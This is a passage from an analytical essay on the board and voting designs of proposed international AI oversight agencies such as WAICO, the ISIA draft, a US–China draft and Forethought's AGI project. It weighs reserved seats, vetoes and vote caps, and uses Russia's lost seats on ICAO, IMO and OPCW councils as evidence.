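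Companies understand the technology and own most of the chips, so an agency would need their cooperation. But an AI company with a seat on the Board might vote on whether to inspect a competitor, which a vaccine maker on Gavi's Board does not do, and it might see the results. Company seats would also favour the United States, because American companies would have a strong claim to any seats that went to the largest owners of compute. It would be safer to let companies advise the Board on technical standards without giving them a vote or access to inspection reports.

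Companies are already gaining a formal role in international discussions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, corporate leaders took part in the G7, and a new AI for Good Global Commission pairs chief executives with heads of state.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Governments have gone furthest with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier proposed in 2025. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August, including Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa but no G7 country.

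The law professor Magliveras (2026) explains that WAICO has only two organs, a Council and a secretariat. The Council's quorum is two-thirds of all member states, so it appears to be a Plenary in which every member has a seat, with no smaller Board. It decides by consensus if it can, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. China therefore has no reserved seat, extra votes or veto.

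If all 37 states ratified the agreement and voted, 25 votes would pass a decision and 13 would block it. The 13 African members could block a decision by themselves, while China would need 12 allies. If only the quorum of 25 attended and voted, 17 votes would pass a decision and nine would block it.

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, which worries Magliveras. With three members, two would be a quorum, and he calculates that one vote in favour could then carry a decision. That is true only if the other member abstains, since one vote out of two is less than two-thirds. He also puts the minimum for an organisation of 29 members at 13 votes, but a two-thirds majority of a 20-member quorum is 14. His broader concern still holds, because two or three early members could adopt the financial rules and decide on membership applications before most of the signatories had joined.

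China's influence would come mainly from outside the voting rules. It devised the organisation and hosts its headquarters. Governments, companies and individuals can make voluntary contributions to the budget if the Council approves them and they do not distort the organisation's purposes. SESEC says it is unclear whether members will have a real say or will in practice adopt Chinese standards.

A powerful state can accept equal votes more easily in WAICO than it could in an inspection agency. WAICO's functions are to share technology, train people and coordinate policies and standards for civilian AI. They do not include inspecting data centres or limiting training runs, so China risks little by being outvoted. However, Magliveras thinks that WAICO could adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty, and that the UN would then find it hard to exclude WAICO from its own AI discussions.

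### The UN's scientific panel

The UN has created a scientific panel whose members are experts, not states. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* describes the panel's main task as an annual report that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The draft terms of reference, published the previous July (UN, 2025), limit the panel to non-military AI. The panel cannot inspect anyone or set limits.

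The United States objected strongly and asked for a recorded vote, which it lost by 117 to 2. The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reports that only Paraguay joined the United States in voting no, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members did not vote. America's allies in Europe and Asia supported the panel.

The panel could go ahead because it can assess published research without American permission. An inspection agency that started after a similar vote would have no access to the United States, which has most of the world's AI compute.

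## Do these designs lock in the states most able to abuse the agency?

The charge of entrenchment has three premises:

1. The states with the most AI capability can do the most harm through the agency.
2. The designs give those states seats or votes because of that capability.
3. Those seats and votes are hard to lose.

If all three claims are true, the designs protect the states most likely to abuse the agency. The argument works well against the US–China draft and against Forethought's AGI project, at least while its interim terms last. It is weaker against the IAEA's Board and the ISIA draft, where a state can keep its seat for decades and still lose every vote. It fails against voting weighted by population, which favours different states.

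### Does capability explain who could do harm?

The states with the most AI capability would gain the most from an exemption or from avoiding inspection. Permission to train a model with more than 10^24 operations is of little use to a state with few chips, and the United States has about 72% of the world's AI compute.

AI capability matters much less for spying. An official from a state with no AI industry can copy an inspection report as easily as an American official can, and that state may have more to gain from it. Russia, for example, would have a permanent seat on the ISIA's Board even though it is not a leader in AI.

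Whether a state able to abuse the agency would do so depends on its government's intentions, and none of these designs makes good conduct a condition for a seat.

The IAEA and the US–China draft favour states because of their technological capability. In Forethought's project, money and existing alliances count too. The concern about locking in the states most able to abuse the agency applies least to the ISIA draft, because only two of its five reserved seats go to leading AI states.

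The argument also depends on a fourth premise, that a seat gives its holder enough power to stop or direct the agency. This is true of a seat with a veto, but not of a seat with only one vote in 15.

The table compares the designs when every member votes. The last row uses the eight-member Board from the worked example on population.

| Design | Who can pass a decision alone | Who can block a decision | What ends a seat or reduces a vote share |
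|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | nobody | any 12 of 35 members, if it needs two-thirds | designated seats: the Board picks another state; elected seats: the two-year term ends |
| ISIA draft | nobody | any 6 of 15 members on the director or an exemption, any 8 on other questions | reserved seats: an amendment that every party accepts, or a change in the Security Council's permanent membership; elected seats: the two-year term ends |
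| US–China draft | nobody | the United States or China alone | an amendment that both accept |
| Forethought's AGI project | the United States, on ordinary decisions | the United States alone; any four of its eight allies on major decisions, if the treaty includes the founders' rule | an amendment, which the United States can block, or new permanent terms |
| Votes by population | nobody | India and China together, if it needs two-thirds | a fall in the state's share of the world's population |

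### How Russia lost three seats and kept a fourth

Russia's record since it invaded Ukraine in 2022 is a good test of whether a powerful state can lose its seat. It has lost elections for seats on the governing councils of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the OPCW, but the IAEA has kept designating it to its Board.

ICAO sets aside part of its 36-member Council for "States of chief importance in air transport". The whole membership votes on who gets these seats, as Uniting Aviation's *The ICAO Assembly has elected this new Council for a three-year term* (2025) explains. In 2022 eleven states stood, and each needed 86 votes in a secret ballot. Russia received 80 and each of the others at least 147, FlightGlobal reported. In 2025 Russia needed 93 votes and received 87, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back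 UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). The next regular election is in 2028.

The IMO has 40 seats on its Council and reserves ten for the states with the largest interest in providing international shipping services. Russia lost one of these ten seats in 2023, and it is not among the 20 regional members on the list that the IMO (2023) published after that election. *Russia fails to win back seat on UN shipping agency's council* (Saul, 2025) reports that it tried again in November 2025 and failed. Eleven states competed for the ten seats. Ships & Ports' *How Ukraine War Cost Russia Its IMO Council Seat* gives Russia's total as 87 of 170 votes, just over half, but the other ten candidates all received more.

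Russia had sat on the OPCW's Board since the organisation began. In November 2023 it competed with Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine for three East European seats and came last, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Fails To Win Seat on Chemical Watchdog Board* (2023).

Russia has lost every year since, with fewer votes each time. In 2024 it received 56 votes, 30 fewer than North Macedonia, which took the last available seat (Perepechko, *Russia was again not accepted into the Executive Council*). In 2025 it received 51 (TASS, *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*). On 24 November 2026 it received 46 and lost to Poland and Estonia, according to UNN's *Россия в четвёртый раз подряд не вошла в Исполнительный совет ОЗХО* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

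Russia lost its seat on the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, even though it almost certainly has the most significant chemical industry in Eastern Europe. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides that the state with that industry should normally hold one of the region's five seats.

These defeats also depended on other states in the region being willing to run against Russia. Regional groups usually avoid a contest by agreeing on one candidate for each seat. The German Federal Foreign Office's *Germany at the 30th Conference of States Parties to the OPCW* (2025) explains that the East European group could not agree on a list that year, so the Plenary voted. Slovakia, Slovenia and Ukraine won seats, while Armenia and Russia lost. If a region's other states depend too much on a powerful neighbour to oppose it, elections will not remove that neighbour.

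Excluding one power can also strengthen its rivals. After the 2026 vote, Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now held more than a third of the seats. Telyashev (2026) reported the complaint for Russian state media in *Более трети мест в совете ОЗХО заняли страны с единым политическим интересом*. If Tarabrin's count is right, the group has at least 14 of the 41 seats, enough to block any decision of substance, though it would need 28 votes to pass one.

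### Why Russia kept its IAEA seat

In June 2024 the IAEA's Board designated Russia as a member for another year. Russia's ambassador described the decision as unanimous, with Ukraine distancing itself from the consensus, according to TASS's *Russia to continue as IAEA Board of Governors member next year* (2024). The IAEA's notice of July 2025 lists Russia again. When the Board designated members for 2026–27, the European Union (2026) said that the IAEA Statute brings obligations as well as privileges, above all for designated members, but still took note of the decision.

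Many of the governments that helped to defeat Russia elsewhere let it keep its seat on the IAEA Board. ICAO and the IMO also reserve seats for leading states, so reserved seats alone do not explain the difference. All members vote at ICAO and the IMO and can reject a state for any reason, whereas the IAEA Board designates members itself and is supposed to consider only a state's nuclear technology and region. The Board can look beyond those criteria, as it did when it removed South Africa in 1977, but it has not done so with Russia.

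Ukrinform's *IAEA Board recognizes direct impact of Russian attacks on nuclear safety* reports that the IAEA Board adopted a resolution on the danger from Russia's attacks on Ukraine's energy infrastructure. Russia has a seat on the Board and could vote against the resolution, but it had no veto.

The same elections might not remove the United States or China. Russia came within six votes of an ICAO seat even after invading a neighbour and being accused of disrupting satellite navigation, which it denies. A state with more money and more allies would probably have won. China won an ICAO seat in 2025, and the United States kept its seat on the IMO Council. According to World Ports' *Russia Loses Bid to Rejoin IMO Council's Top Category*, the American candidacy had attracted attention because of President Trump's criticism of UN institutions.

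The third premise is therefore true of the reserved seats in the AI drafts, because no Plenary votes on them. It is less certain whether members would use such a vote against the two strongest AI states.

### The five abuses under each design

A state could most easily shield a facility from inspection under the US–China draft, where either state can refuse. In Forethought's project, the United States could block enforcement against itself because enforcement is a major decision. On the ISIA's Board, a permanent member would need seven other members to vote with it, or five others to stay away with it to deny the meeting a quorum. If votes were weighted by population, no state could protect itself alone.

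Article VII of the text that If Anyone Builds It published contains another possible loophole. It would let the ISIA vary its checks according to a data centre's "sensitivity as relevant to national security". That is a sensible way to protect military secrets, but a state could also use it to ask for lighter checks on the sites where it was most likely to cheat.

Any eight members of the ISIA's Board could use inspections against a rival. The United States and China could use them against a third state but not against each other. In Forethought's project, the United States alone could probably refuse another country's training run. If votes were allocated by population, India, China and Africa could together send inspectors to American data centres.

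Article XIII of the ISIA draft would limit what a hostile government could learn by denying governments access to models they did not train, unless the owner agreed. But the director could share detailed information with governments or the public if the director thought this might be necessary to reduce the risk of human extinction. A director who favoured one side could use this power to expose the other side's secrets.

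Both treaty drafts allow Protective Actions without the Board's prior approval. These actions favour states with strong armed forces, whether or not they have a seat. On the ISIA's Board, eight members could at least find an action unjustified even if the attacker voted against the finding.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full inspection only of states without nuclear weapons, so the IAEA's Board never had to exempt the strongest nuclear states. An AI treaty could similarly exempt states that already had advanced systems, and a fair voting rule on the agency's board would not remove that exemption.

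The US–China draft lets the Board or its staff grant exemptions, provided only that the director agrees and neither state objects. The ISIA's five permanent members would need the support of the director and five elected members to grant one, if all 15 members voted. In Forethought's project, the United States could probably approve its own companies' training runs alone. Under a two-thirds rule based on population, India and China could together block an American exemption.

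The IAEA offers the best protection against a compliant director, because its Plenary must approve the Board's choice. At the ISIA, ten votes on the Board would decide the appointment.

Neither the United States nor China could impose its preferred director on the other, but either could keep the post empty. Only the director can make emergency changes to the training limits, and Article III of the draft does not provide for an acting director, so nobody could make those changes during a vacancy.

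In the project Forethought proposes, the choice of the company that builds AGI matters at least as much as the division of seats and votes, and the United States could reject any company it disliked.

No single state can block an amendment to the rules for the IAEA's Board, although the process can be slow, as the stalled 1999 amendment shows. The ISIA draft is much stricter. A third of the parties must support an amendment before anyone formally considers it, and even if the Board then recommends it, any one party can defeat it by rejecting it within 90 days. France could therefore keep its seat even if every other party wanted to give it to South Korea.

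The two vetoes in the US–China draft and the American share in Forethought's project would be just as secure. If votes were allotted by population, a government would keep its votes even without such protection, however badly it behaved.

### Would powerful states stay out?

The main defence of reserved seats is that an agency needs powerful states, which will not join without such seats. Scher and colleagues expect the Security Council's permanent members, and other states with large economies or armed forces, to join only if the agreement serves their interests.

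Governments have made similar arguments about the IAEA. In 1969, according to Mayhew, India endorsed the view that the most advanced states had to take part directly and continuously in the agency's work. In 1970 the Soviet Union warned that upsetting the Board's political balance might discourage states from joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Both had designated seats to protect, but the agency needed their cooperation.

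The International Seabed Authority is the usual example of what can go wrong. States created it to avoid conflict over deep-sea minerals before mining became practical. The United States has not joined, which Forethought's overview attributes to the lack of weighted voting, but the history is more complicated.

The United States rejected the original treaty in 1982, partly because it had no guaranteed place on the Board. Negotiators revised the terms in 1994, largely to win over the United States and other industrial countries. They divided the Board into the chambers described earlier, so that three of the four large investors could stop a decision. They also promised one of the four seats for large consumers to the state that had the world's largest economy when the treaty took effect, which was the United States. The US government signed the revised terms, but the Senate has never approved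 them.

A reserved seat and a strong blocking position were therefore not enough to persuade the most powerful state to join. The concessions probably helped persuade others, since Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom all joined between 1994 and 1997.

The OPCW is evidence that powerful states will sometimes join an agency without reserved seats. China, Russia and the United States all accepted its inspections without permanent seats or vetoes, and Russia is still a member after four defeats. But chemical weapons were losing their military value when these states joined, while AI is becoming more useful to armed forces, so governments would probably demand more protection in an AI agency.

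### States that ignore or starve an agency

A powerful state can also defy an agency however its Board is made up. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits under a US law for American companies to mine the international seabed, bypassing the Seabed Authority. A better seat on the Authority's Board would not have prevented the order.

A state can also withhold money. In 2011, after UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine as a member, the United States stopped paying its dues, which were about 22% of the agency's budget. World Ports reports that Russia was behind on its IMO contributions in 2025, but does not connect the arrears with Russia's lost seat.

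The ISIA draft would base contributions on the UN's scale, under which the United States pays 22% and China 20%. The Board could cap any state's contribution, which would make the agency less dependent on either country. The US–China draft has no such protection, since only those two states would pay.

This reply weakens the case for reserved seats, because a seat does not guarantee cooperation. It also weakens the case against them, because a state with most of the world's chips would be dangerous even without a seat.

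The Board's design still affects what an agency can do about a powerful violator. If the accused state has no veto, the Board can publish a finding against it that other governments can use to justify sanctions or limits on chip exports.

### Published criteria and regular redesignation

One remedy is to publish the criteria for reserved seats and apply them again every few years. The IAEA's expert group failed to agree on how to weigh its seven criteria in the 1990s, but an AI treaty would not have to combine its criteria into one score. In the 1969–70 negotiations, Belgium proposed three categories of IAEA seat, based on installed nuclear capacity, fuel-cycle activity and broader interests in nuclear technology. An AI agency could have some seats for the states with the most compute and others for the leading chipmakers. States would still argue about how many seats each category deserved.

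Under such criteria, France, Russia and the United Kingdom would probably lose the seats that the ISIA draft reserves for them, but the United States and China would keep theirs. Published criteria would therefore help remove outdated privileges but do little to prevent abuse.

Letting the Plenary choose among the qualified states, as ICAO does, would be a stronger remedy. It would work only if there were more candidates than seats or if each candidate needed a majority. A secret ballot would also make it safer for weaker states to vote against a powerful one.

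The founders could include either rule in a new treaty. Adding either one later, once the ISIA draft was in force, would require every party to agree, including the five states that might lose their seats. At the IAEA, the Board could probably adopt published criteria as guidelines on its own, but electing the designated members would require an amendment.

The adjustment mechanism that Trager and colleagues suggest is the closest equivalent in an AI proposal. Neither the ISIA draft nor the US–China draft includes criteria or elections for its reserved seats.

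### A cap on any state's votes

A cap on votes matters only where states have different numbers of them. Intelsat's permanent agreement limited each member to 40% of the vote. If Forethought's project did the same and divided the excess among the other members, the United States could no longer pass an ordinary decision alone, however many shares companies bought. It would need just over 10% of the total vote from the other members, who would hold 60%.

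A member with 40% of the votes, the most the cap allows, could still block any decision that needed two-thirds, because the others would have only 60%. A cap of one-third or lower would remove that veto. Intelsat kept the 40% cap but avoided the veto by having a second way to pass decisions, which ignored the size of members' shares.

The United States would have to accept a cap on voting shares before the project began, since it could block an amendment to add one later. It might accept a cap of 40% more readily than a cap of one third, because at 40% it would keep its veto over major decisions. None of the AI proposals includes a cap.

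### Majorities in separate groups

Requiring support from several groups of states makes it harder for one group to use the agency against the others. It also lets each group block decisions, so it suits exemptions and amendments better than urgent inspections.

Choosing the groups is difficult because political alignments change. In 1961 the Soviet Union complained that the Western powers and their allies had an "automatic voting majority", and argued for dividing the IAEA's Board equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. Under this plan, a third of the Board would have belonged to a bloc that collapsed about 30 years later. Groups based on a state's current role, such as chip producers and countries without advanced AI, would be easier to update.

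The Seabed Authority's rule that a tie in a chamber does not block a decision could also weaken the vetoes in the US–China draft. Suppose the United States and China formed one chamber and elected members formed another. If the United States wanted to inspect a site in China and China objected, their chamber would be tied, and the elected members could decide. Both states would have to oppose a decision to block it.

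The United States and China would both have to give up their vetoes for this to work. In return, each would gain a chance to inspect the other even if the other objected, which the current draft does not offer. China might still refuse if it expected American allies to control the second chamber. The double majority of compute and population would appeal to China even less, because it would give only the United States a veto.

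Trager and colleagues suggest a Board with several groups but do not require a majority in each. The nearest equivalent to that requirement in an AI proposal is MacAskill's founders' rule, which would protect America's allies but not the countries outside the founding group.

### No vote in one's own case

The Chemical Weapons Convention bars both the state that requests a challenge inspection and the state to be inspected from the Board's vote on whether to stop it. The ISIA and US–China drafts adopt the convention's challenge inspections but omit this rule.

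Barring members from voting on their own cases would make little difference on the ISIA's Board. An inspection of a member's territory would need the support of eight of the other 14 members whether that member voted against it or was barred from voting. A member seeking an exemption would need the votes of ten other members instead of nine. The treaty would also have to leave the barred member out of the total, since otherwise its missing vote would count against an inspection.

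Under this rule, a permanent member could still avoid an inspection by persuading seven other members, such as allies, to oppose it. The rule also would not work on a Board of two, as in the US–China draft.

Barring a state from decisions about its own training runs would be most useful where that state has a large share of the votes. In Forethought's project, the rule would remove the United States' 52 votes from decisions about American training runs. If all the other shares carried votes, an American company would then need more than 24 of the remaining 48 to have a run approved. The United States would have to accept the rule before signing the treaty, because afterwards it could block an amendment to add it.
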